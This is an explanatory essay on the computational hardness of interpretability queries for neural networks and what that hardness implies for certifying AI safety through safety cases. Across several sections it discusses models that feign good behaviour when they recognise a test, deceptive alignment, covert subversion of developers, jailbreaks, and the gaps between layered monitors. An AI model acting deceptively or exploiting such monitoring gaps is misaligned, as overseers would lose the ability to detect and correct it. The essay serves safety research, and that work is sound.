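# What the hardness of explaining neural networks means for certifying AI safety through interpretability

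## Explanations and complexity classes: what the rest requires

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, set by a training procedure. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network computes and why it produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of that research, looks for the explanation in the network's internal parts. Some AI developers hope to use such explanations as evidence that a powerful model is safe to release. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they require, bears on that hope because researchers have proved that several natural kinds of explanation are infeasible to compute for neural networks in the worst case.

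The evidence would support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Certifying a model means accepting that argument. If a step in the argument relies on an explanation of the model, the certifier needs to know exactly what the explanation guarantees and for which inputs.

### Sufficient reasons

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject papers. The editor tells a rejected author that the paper was longer than 10 pages and its font was smaller than 11 points, and that changing anything else in it could not have changed the decision. Those two facts are a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features whose values guarantee the model's output regardless of the other features.

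Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, put the definition in symbols. Take a model f, an input x and a set S of features. S is a sufficient reason for f(x) if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z,

where the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from z. Each way of filling in the other features is a "completion".

For example, the function f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1, outputs 1 on the input (1,1,1). The set {x₃} is a sufficient reason for this output because, when x₃ is 1, f outputs 1 for all four combinations of x₁ and x₂. The set {x₁, x₂} is also sufficient because f outputs 1 when both are 1, whatever the value of x₃. But {x₁} alone is not sufficient, because f outputs 0 if x₂ and x₃ are both 0.

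Both {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature from either set makes it insufficient. Only {x₃} is minimum, meaning the smallest sufficient set. The difference matters in practice because the obvious search finds subset-minimal reasons and may miss the minimum. Bassan and colleagues describe this search, which starts with every feature, tries removing each in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining features are still sufficient. Removing x₁ and then x₂ leaves {x₃}, but removing x₃ first leaves {x₁, x₂}, and the search ends there because both features are now needed. With a thousand features, the search takes a thousand sufficiency checks, though each check may require a lot of computation.

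The literature has several names for nearly the same idea, including prime-implicant explanations, anchors and sufficient input subsets, which Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) list in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*. The term "sufficient reason" comes from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) applies it to a case with the same structure as f and features S, B and U, where the only two sufficient reasons are a positive S, and a positive B together with a positive U. The term's meaning varies between papers. Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as subset-minimal, and *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) restates their definition. Barceló and colleagues use the term more widely and treat minimality as a separate requirement, which makes it easier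 to ask how much computational difficulty each requirement adds.

Everything above concerned the single input (1,1,1). At (0,0,0), where f outputs 0, {x₃} does not suffice, because setting x₁ and x₂ to 1 would flip the output. The subset-minimal reasons there are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. An explanation is local if it is valid for one given input or a finite set of them, and global if it is valid for every possible input. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as one set of features that is a local sufficient reason at every input. For f, that set has to contain all three features. If x₁ or x₂ is left out, changing it flips the output at (1,1,0), and if x₃ is left out, changing it flips the output at (0,0,0). So a function with a one-feature explanation at some input may have no global explanation shorter than the full list of its features.

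When all inputs have the same number of features, a sufficient reason always exists because the whole input is one. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that the whole input may not be sufficient when inputs vary in length and the explanation is a fragment that longer inputs may also contain. For example, the one-word review "great" is positive, but the review "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the full text of the first review does not guarantee its label.

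### Circuits and faithfulness

A sufficient reason concerns only a network's inputs and ignores its internal structure, which is what circuits describe. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network as a graph of components and a circuit as a part of that graph hypothesised to drive some behaviour. Depending on the level of detail the researcher chooses, the components may be single neurons, the convolution filters that detect patterns in images, or the attention heads that move information between words in a language model.

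Researchers test a circuit by running the model while replacing the activation of every component outside the circuit, which is called patching. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another input. A circuit is sufficient if, under patching, it reproduces the full model's behaviour on a stated set of inputs.

Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes over a stated set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues treat it as a yes/no test, which a circuit passes if its output differs from the model's by no more than a chosen tolerance on every input in the set. If the set is a finite sample, the researcher can run both and compare their outputs. If it is a region containing infinitely many inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph, the researcher needs a neural network verifier, a program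 that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region.

Hadad and colleagues also give a toy network that separates several senses in which a circuit can be "minimal". It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the XOR of six nodes, where XOR is 1 when an odd number of the values it combines are 1. The nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = (x₁ XOR x₂), and v₆ = 0. Identical pairs cancel, so the whole network computes x₂. Leaving a node out means fixing it at 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

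| Faithful circuit | Size | Strongest sense in which it is minimal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ to v₆ | 6 | quasi-minimal | v₁ cannot go, but v₆ can |
| v₁ to v₅ | 5 | locally minimal | no single node can go, but the pair v₂, v₃ can |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 | locally minimal | no single node can go, but the pair v₂, v₃ can |
| v₂, v₄ | 2 | subset-minimal | v₂ alone gives x₁, and v₄ alone gives x₁ XOR x₂ |
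| v₁ | 1 | minimum | no smaller circuit gives x₂ |

A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one known part that cannot be removed. This is a weak property, and even the full six-node network has it. However, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of faithfulness tests that grows only logarithmically with the network's size. A circuit is locally minimal if no single node can be removed, and subset-minimal if no group of nodes can be removed either. The five-node circuit is locally minimal by Hadad and colleagues' own definition, because removing any one of its nodes changes the output, but they present it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. The full network is a clearer example of that.

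For sufficient reasons, local minimality and subset-minimality coincide, and Bassan and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. They coincide because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. A faithful circuit, however, can become unfaithful when a node is added. In the toy network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not, because v₂ brings in an x₁ that nothing cancels. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if a circuit that passes it still passes when enlarged. With a monotonic test, the one-at-a-time search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Otherwise it can stop at a circuit far larger than necessary.

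The same network shows how much a judgment of faithfulness depends on the test. The circuit {v₂} computes x₁, which equals x₂ on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), so a tester who sampled only those two inputs would judge it faithful. The patching value also matters. If we fix the five absent nodes at 1 instead of 0, the circuit {v₁}, the best in the table, always outputs the opposite of x₂.

### The shape of a question

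Finding an explanation with a stated property and checking whether a given explanation has it are separate tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty. To compare difficulties, complexity theorists turn a search into a yes/no question. For example, "find the smallest sufficient reason" becomes "is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" For f at (1,1,1), the answer is no when k is 0 and yes when k is 1, so the smallest sufficient reason has one feature. Anyone who had a smallest reason could answer the yes/no question by counting its features, so the search is hard whenever the yes/no question is.

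Theorists classify problems as easy or hard by how quickly the running time grows as the problem gets larger. They call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs one million, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The class P contains the yes/no questions that a fast method can answer, such as whether any name appears twice on a guest list.

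If some guests on the same list have quarrelled, is there a way to seat everyone at three large tables so that no two who have quarrelled share one? Nobody knows a fast method that works for every guest list. But if the answer is yes, a seating plan proves it, and anyone can check the plan quickly. NP is the class of "is there…?" questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly.

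The reverse question is whether every seating at three tables puts some quarrelling pair together. A "no" has a short certificate, a seating that keeps every such pair apart, while a "yes" seems to require going through all the seatings. This question is in coNP, the class of "for all" questions. Checking a sufficient reason is also a "for all" question. One bad completion is enough to refute the claim that {x₁} suffices for f, but confirming that {x₃} suffices requires showing that no completion is bad. With three features, two are free, so there are four completions to check. With a hundred free features there are 2¹⁰⁰, unless the structure of the model offers a shortcut.

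A traveller who asks whether some suitcase of at most ten items will do for every combination of weather, invitations and mishaps is asking a question of a different form: "is there a choice such that, for all responses, some condition holds?" Such questions make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking one given suitcase against every combination of events is a coNP task. Asking for a sufficient reason with at most k features has the same form, where the features are the items packed and the completions are the combinations of events.

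#P contains counting problems, such as how many seating plans avoid every quarrel. A count also answers the NP question, since any number above zero means yes, and it gives proportions. If we know only that x₁ = 1 in an input to f, three of the four possible completions give the output 1. So {x₁} is not a sufficient reason, but the output is 1 with probability 3/4 if the other features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Barceló and colleagues report that theorists widely believe NP is harder than P, Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and #P is harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

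These classes measure difficulty by the size of the whole problem, but sometimes the difficulty comes from one quantity that happens to be small. Suppose the host may leave out k guests and wants no quarrels among those who come. The host picks any quarrelling pair, considers leaving out each of the two in turn, and in each case picks another quarrelling pair from the guests who remain. After k rounds there are at most 2ᵏ cases to check. For k = 10 that is 1,024, whether the list has a hundred names or ten thousand. Such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable, which means that its running time can grow exponentially or faster in the chosen quantity but is polynomial in everything else.

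If the host wants k guests who have all met one another, no comparable trick is known. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of 10 among 1,000 guests. Some methods are faster than checking every group, but in all of them k remains in the exponent of the number of guests. This problem is W[1]-hard for the quantity k, and theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the quantity in question. A small k still helps, but the search quickly becomes impractical as the guest list grows.

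### What a hardness theorem asserts

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it quickly, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving all of them. A problem that is NP-hard and also in NP is NP-complete. The same terms apply to the other classes, so a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ. Proving that a problem is hard requires such a translation, because a question can have the form of a class without being hard for it. For example, "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" has the Σ₂ᵖ form for every kind of model, but it is easy to answer for simple enough models.

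A hardness theorem therefore rules out fast methods only under an assumption. If P and NP are different, no fast method gives the right answer on every instance of an NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe they are different, but nobody has proved it, and if they turned out to be equal, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would equal P too. Under a similar belief, a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem would have no fast method even for someone with instant answers to every NP question. W[1]-hardness relies on a separate assumption, also unproved but widely held, that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

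The condition also requires a method to succeed on every instance. These theorems therefore don't rule out a method that works on most networks but fails or runs forever on a few, or one that gives approximate answers, unless a separate theorem covers approximation. Complexity classes also don't apply to a single yes/no question about a single network, because a program could simply print the correct answer, although the difficulty of knowing which answer is correct would remain.

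## Stating what the certificate is supposed to claim

A hardness theorem is about a precisely stated problem, so it is relevant to a safety case only if the safety case makes a precise claim. Developers' hopes for interpretability range from finding many of a model's faults to ruling out whole classes of them, and these two aims require very different evidence.

### What developers want from a model's internals

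*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes several ways to argue that a powerful model is safe enough: the model is not capable of serious harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model would not use its capabilities to cause it. In *safety cases*, Anthropic said that the first argument was probably the cleanest for the models of the time, but that it was "not yet obvious" how to rule out some threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. The first argument stops working as models become more capable, and a strategic model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Evidence from inside the model is attractive because it does not depend only on how the model behaves when observed.

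In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, and he expected such tests to be a key part of deciding how to deploy the most capable models.

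By saying "most," Amodei concedes that some problems would escape detection. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggests that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks" and set bounds on the range of possible errors. The claim that all jailbreaks are blocked covers every prompt anyone could write, so a scan that finds most problems would not establish it.

Amodei's evidence supports the weaker aim. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic had also identified over 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the catalogue covered perhaps 3%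 of them. A researcher can find a problem in that 3%, but finding none there is not evidence about the other 97% unless there is some reason to think the two parts are alike.

OpenAI uses models' internal activity for a narrower purpose. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation classifiers, which inspect this activity at each token (a word or fragment of a word) the model generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to slower and more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls the classifiers "activation probes" and places them at layer 0 of the monitoring system, below an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated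 investigation. A probe only has to detect a pattern of activity that tends to accompany bad behaviour, so it can be useful even if nobody has found a faithful circuit or knows how the model works.

Published accounts of OpenAI's plans for safety cases give model internals a small role, if any. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the technical safeguards as alignment training, containment and monitoring, and says the guidelines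 do not cover deployment. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a review process in which a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run.

Neither account mentions a requirement to explain the model's internals, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* doesn't either. Mowshowitz thought the guidelines were a good list but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

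Later in 2026, OpenAI brought in the interpretability company Goodfire. Under the agreement, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, names three approaches: fixed sets of evaluations, monitoring, and adversarial auditing. It does not list interpretability separately.

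The same month, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported an OpenAI proposal that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the models, and it says monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

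### Interpretability as one layer among several

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes that interpretability can deliver high reliability. In a 2025 post written in a personal capacity, *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai*, he argues that it is one imperfect layer of defence and cannot certify a model on its own. He once believed it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. He later corrected the post because Amodei's essay does not explicitly make the stronger claim. Both think interpretability is worth having, but they disagree about how much a safety case could rely on it.

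*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Nanda's side. The survey warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and says it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. It also distinguishes "ambitious" interpretability, which works towards a complete mechanistic understanding of a model, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful safety interventions and measures progress on proxy tasks. A probe that catches some bad behaviour is a success by the pragmatic standard, even if most of the model remains unexplained. A certificate that no part of the model can produce the behaviour seems to need something closer to the ambitious standard.

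One reply to Nanda is that the alternatives to interpretability are weaker. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but is obviously unreliable. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. This is a good reason to include interpretability among the layers of safety measures, but it does not show that interpretability is reliable.

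Amodei's other reply is that the matter is not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes developers better at diagnosing problems. That is true, but such advances give less support to a claim that a problem is absent, because a method that inspects twice as much of the model may still leave most of it uninspected.

Several imperfect layers could still add up to an adequate safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using multiple protections so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10% do.

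The arrangement of the layers also matters. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, the later stages examine what the activation classifiers escalate, so this chain cannot catch an action that the classifiers miss, however good the later stages are. A sandbox that cuts the model off from the internet does not depend on the classifiers in this way, because it blocks a connection whether or not a monitor detected the attempt. A certifier would want to know each layer's miss rate and how often the layers miss the same action.

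### Five kinds of safety claim

A safety case argues for safety only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and the context determines which inputs the argument has to cover. Take a company that lets an AI agent work on its computer network and wants assurance that the agent will not leak passwords. Five quite different sentences might appear in the safety case:

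| Kind of claim | Example sentence | Quantifier | Set of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-decision | "The agent refused request 4,712 because the recipient was outside the company, whatever else the request said." | For this one output, and for every completion | Request 4,712, with everything except the recipient free to vary |
| Region | "The agent refuses each of these 500 test requests, even if up to three words are replaced by listed synonyms." | For every input in the region | The 500 requests and their permitted variants |
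| Distribution | "On requests like last month's, the agent leaks a password less than once in 100,000 requests." | For nearly every input | Requests drawn at random from a stated source |
| Universal | "No request can make the agent leak a password." | For every input | Everything the agent can receive |
| Goal | "The agent has no hidden aim that conflicts with its instructions." | There is no such aim | None stated |

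A claim about one decision may also cover other decisions. The statement that the agent refused request 4,712 only records what happened. Adding that the recipient was a sufficient reason implies that the agent would refuse every request with the same recipient. Claims about single decisions matter most where a person has a right to know the basis of a decision. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. He also describes a circuit that leads a model from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing that circuit explains one answer, but it does not establish that the model answers other geography questions in the same way.

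A region grows quickly as more word replacements are allowed. If a test request has 40 words and each has five listed synonyms, there are about 1.25 million versions with at most three words replaced, and a tester could run all of them. With up to ten replacements there are nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ versions, which would take about 280,000 years to run at a thousand a second. However large the region, the claim doesn't cover requests that resemble none of the 500 test requests.

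A certifier making a distribution claim has to ask how many inputs the system will receive and who will choose them. An agent that handles 50,000 requests a day could leak a password every two days, on average, without exceeding a rate of one in 100,000. That may be tolerable if the requests come from ordinary staff and the passwords matter little. But someone trying to extract a password will look for requests that cause a leak. If one strange phrase always causes a leak and no employee ever types it, an attacker who types it will succeed even though the distribution claim is true. When an attacker can choose the input, the certifier needs a region claim that covers the attacker's options or, failing that, a universal claim.

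The universal claim implies no leaks in any region or from any distribution. It is also the hardest to test, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens alone. Amodei's hope of blocking all jailbreaks falls into this category.

Unlike the other four claims, a goal claim specifies no inputs. The universal claim and the goal claim in the table do not imply each other. An agent without a hidden aim could leak a password by mistake, and an agent with one might never leak a password because leaking would not serve its aim. To test the goal claim, someone must first define a hidden aim in terms of the agent's behaviour or internals.

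Real assurance work mixes these kinds of claim. Mowshowitz quotes the plan for an assessment at OpenAI by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which is close to a goal claim, and it breaks the question into four parts:

- "Training did not incentivize subversion" concerns the training process and leaves open what the model learned from it.
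- "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" covers a finite set of tests. (Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)
- "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" covers a finite set of past events, and with complete records an assessor could in principle check every one.
- "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" concerns cases that may never have occurred, so the records of actual use cannot settle it.

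All four could be true of a model that would subvert its developers in some situation that hasn't yet come up in training, testing or internal use. Apollo's evidence would make that less likely, but how much less depends on how well the tests and records represent the situations the model will encounter later.

### Detecting a problem and certifying its absence

Write D for the set of inputs in question and bad(x) for "the model does something unacceptable on input x". Detecting a problem means establishing

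there is an x in D such that bad(x),

and certifying its absence means establishing

for every x in D, not bad(x).

These two claims have the same forms as the "is there" and "for all" questions of NP and coNP, and they differ in the same way in what it takes to prove them. One leaked password proves the first, but a million requests without a leak prove the second only if they are all of D.

The same inequality applies to a scan of a model's internals. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models have a certain fault, and that a scan catches the fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. It flags 180 models and clears 820, of which 20 are faulty. A clean scan therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 2.4%. If the scan catches only half the faults, it clears 900 models, of which 100 are faulty, so a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 11%.

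A reduction from 20% to 2.4% is valuable and may be all that a safety case needs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A 2.4% chance could be acceptable for a fault with modest consequences, but it would not be for one that could cause a catastrophe. Either way, the certifier has to know the catch rate. Developers can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the scan finds, as in Anthropic's team exercise, but they can plant only the faults they have thought of, and training might produce others that are harder to find.

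To certify absence without relying on a catch rate, the certifier must cover every input in D. Testing inputs one by one is feasible only when D is small. For a larger D, the certifier needs an argument that covers many inputs at once. A sufficient reason is a small-scale argument of this kind, since it covers even requests that nobody has written yet.

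## Looking up how hard the question is

A sufficient reason or a faithful circuit can support a safety case only if someone can compute it. The table below shows how hard it is to answer the questions an assessor is most likely to meet. All the results are for multilayer perceptrons, networks arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

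The results on input features come from Barceló and colleagues and from *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019). *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies the questions about circuits. The table introduces two classes. PP contains questions of the form "do more than half of the possibilities meet a condition?", and NP^PP contains questions of the form "is there a choice for which more than half of the possibilities meet a condition?"

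| Query | What is asked | Finding | Checking a given answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sufficient reason | Do some k features fix this output, whatever the others are? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Small probable reason | Do some k features give this output for at least a share δ of completions? | NP^PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Minimum change | Does changing at most k features alter this output? | NP-complete | P |
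| Counting completions | How many completions of a partial input give the output 1? | #P-complete | – |
| Sufficient circuit, one input | Do some k neurons, run alone, reproduce the output? | NP-complete | P |
| Sufficient circuit, all inputs | Do some k neurons, run alone, reproduce every output? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Ablated circuit, one input | Does removing some k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | P |
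| Patched circuit, listed inputs | Do some k neurons, set to their activations on input y, produce y's output on every listed input? | NP-complete | P |
| Necessary circuit, one input | Do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | in coNP |
| Circuit robustness, one input | Is the output the same after removing any k neurons from a given group? | – | coNP-complete |
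| Counting sufficient circuits, one input | How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | – |
| Quasi-minimal circuit, one input | Which sufficient circuit has a known neuron that it cannot lose? | P | P |
| Concept neurons | Which neurons are active on every input in one list and on none in another? | P | P |

The last column assumes that somebody supplies the features or neurons and the checker has to count them and confirm that they have the stated property. It does not cover confirming that no smaller set would do. That would require showing that the answer to the finding question is "no" for k − 1, which is as hard as answering the finding question itself. A certifier can usually skip this check, because a sufficient reason guarantees the output whether or not a smaller one exists.

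A region claim, that no altered input within a given region flips the output, is a "no" answer to the minimum-change question in the table. One such input refutes the claim, and running the model on it once confirms that the output flips. Establishing that no such input exists is coNP-complete.

### From a formula to a network

The coNP entry for sufficient reasons has a short proof. Barceló and colleagues turn an arbitrary logical formula into a network, so that a question about the formula becomes a question about the network. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

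NOT a = ReLU(1 − a)

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

In the second line, a + b − 1 equals 1 when a and b are both 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, and ReLU turns either result into 0. The third line comes from rewriting "a or b" as "not (not a and not b)".

The earlier example f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ becomes a network that computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), then h₂ = ReLU(1 − h₁ − x₃), and outputs 1 − h₂. On the input (1,1,0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the network outputs 1, as f does. On (1,0,0), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, so the network outputs 0, again matching f.

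Small changes turn this into a proper multilayer perceptron. Each neuron can receive values only from the previous layer, so x₃ needs an extra neuron, ReLU(x₃) = x₃, to carry it past the first layer. Connections the formula doesn't use get weight 0. Each logical operation takes a few neurons, plus any needed to carry values forward, so a program can build the network quickly even from a long formula.

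The empty set of features is a sufficient reason for the network's output exactly when the network gives the same output on every input, because every input is a completion when no feature is held fixed. This happens exactly when the formula is constant. The formula for f is not constant, but "x₁ OR NOT x₁" is, and its network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₁)) = 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 for either value of x₁.

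Suppose somebody had a fast method for checking sufficient reasons. They could use it to find out whether any given formula is true for all values of its variables:

1. Build the network and run it on the input where every feature is 0.
2. If the output is 0, the formula is false there, so the answer is no.
3. If the output is 1, ask the checker whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for it. The checker's answer is the answer to the question about the formula.

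Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so checking sufficient reasons is coNP-hard. Checking them is also in coNP, as explained in the first section, so it is coNP-complete.

The empty set corresponds to the universal claim in a safety case. For example, a network might output 1 if an agent would leak a password in response to a request and 0 if it would not. The claim "No request can make the agent leak a password" then means that the output is 0 on some request and that the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output.

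A small change to the construction gives the entry for checking a circuit on all inputs. For a formula F, let one neuron g compute NOT F, and let the network output 1 when g is 0 and 0 when g is 1. The full network then computes F. Removing g fixes its value at 0, so the remaining circuit outputs 1 on every input. It agrees with the full network on every input exactly when F is always true.

### Adding the choice of a set

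When k = 0, the only candidate is the empty set, so the finding question is no harder than the checking question. For larger k, we have to choose the features before we can check them, which adds "is there a set of features" before "for all completions" in the question. An input with 100 binary features has about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of exactly 10 features, and each set leaves 2⁹⁰ completions.

Each half of that question, choosing the features and checking that they suffice, is easier in some models than in others. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, both are easy because each feature contributes separately to a sum. Suppose the model outputs 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ is at least 4, and the input is (1,1,1). Holding x₁ at 1 guarantees a sum of at least 5, so {x₁} is a smallest sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues prove that holding the most influential features first, until no setting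 of the others can change the output, always finds a smallest reason for a linear model. For a decision tree, checking a reason is fast but finding a small one is NP-complete, so only the choice is hard. In a multilayer perceptron, both are hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

Barceló and colleagues show that the finding question is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ by starting from a problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The input to that problem is a formula made of several terms joined by OR, where each term joins variables or their negations by AND. The task is to decide whether making some set of at most k parts of the last term true is enough to make the whole formula true, whatever values the remaining variables take.

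This closely resembles asking for a sufficient reason, except that a sufficient reason may use variables from outside the last term. If we write f as x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂), its last term is x₁ AND x₂. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone forces f to be true, so for k = 1 the answer is no. But {x₃} is a one-feature sufficient reason at (1,1,1), so a direct translation would give the answer yes.

The remedy is to make the outside variables too expensive to use. For k = 1, replace x₃ with two copies, p and q, and require both versions of the formula to hold:

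((x₁ AND x₂) OR p) AND ((x₁ AND x₂) OR q).

Holding p at 1 now settles only the first half, so no single feature is sufficient and the answer is correctly no. In general, the construction uses k + 1 copies of every outside variable and k + 1 versions of the formula. A set of at most k features cannot include an outside variable from every version, so in at least one version the features from the last term must be sufficient on their own.

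### Allowing a few exceptions

An assessor might accept a reason that holds for 99% of completions. Wäldchen and colleagues call a set of features δ-relevant if fixing those features and choosing the others uniformly at random leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. For f at (1,1,1), {x₁} is δ-relevant for any δ up to 3/4.

Tolerating exceptions makes the exact question harder. One bad completion is no longer enough to rule out a proposed set, so checking the set requires counting what share of completions are bad. This counting accounts for the PP in the table, and the NP comes from choosing the set.

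Checking is much easier if the assessor accepts either answer in borderline cases. A set must then pass if it is δ-relevant and fail if its probability is below δ − γ, and either answer is acceptable in between. The checker can run the model on random completions and count how often the output stays the same. Wäldchen and colleagues show that 2 ln 3 / γ² samples, rounded up, give a correct answer with probability at least 2/3. For γ = 0.01, that is 21,973 samples, regardless of the number of features. More samples reduce the chance of error.

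This guarantee is weaker than it may sound for a language model, because it concerns uniformly random completions. Random strings of tokens are mostly gibberish, so a set that is 99% relevant by this definition might fail on far more than 1% of the requests people actually write. Sampling also doesn't make it easy to find a small set, which is NP-hard even with the gap.

### Choosing neurons

To check whether a circuit is sufficient for a single input, the assessor only has to run the circuit and the full model and compare their outputs. But finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-complete. The proof uses the problem from the first section, in which a host wants k guests who have all met one another.

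Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, turn the guest list into a network with one input, one output, one neuron for each guest and one for each pair who have met. With suitable weights, a pair's neuron is active only if both guests' neurons are present, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active. For k = 4, the circuit needs six active pair neurons. A circuit of 12 neurons has room for those six, the input, the output and four guests. Six pairs among four guests means that all four have met each other, so a 12-neuron circuit exists exactly when the host can find four such guests.

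The search is hard even though researchers can inspect every weight and activation in this network. Adolfi and colleagues use this result to challenge a common hope in cognitive science, that artificial networks are easier to reverse-engineer than brains because researchers can observe and alter every part of them. Full access makes each experiment easy to run, but the number of possible experiments is still enormous.

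The circuits in this proof leave out neurons by setting them to zero, which critics consider arbitrary. The problem is still NP-complete when those neurons are patched with activations from another input instead. Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether small sufficient circuits might be so common that a careless search would find one by chance. Counting them would answer that for a particular network, but the counting problem is #P-complete.

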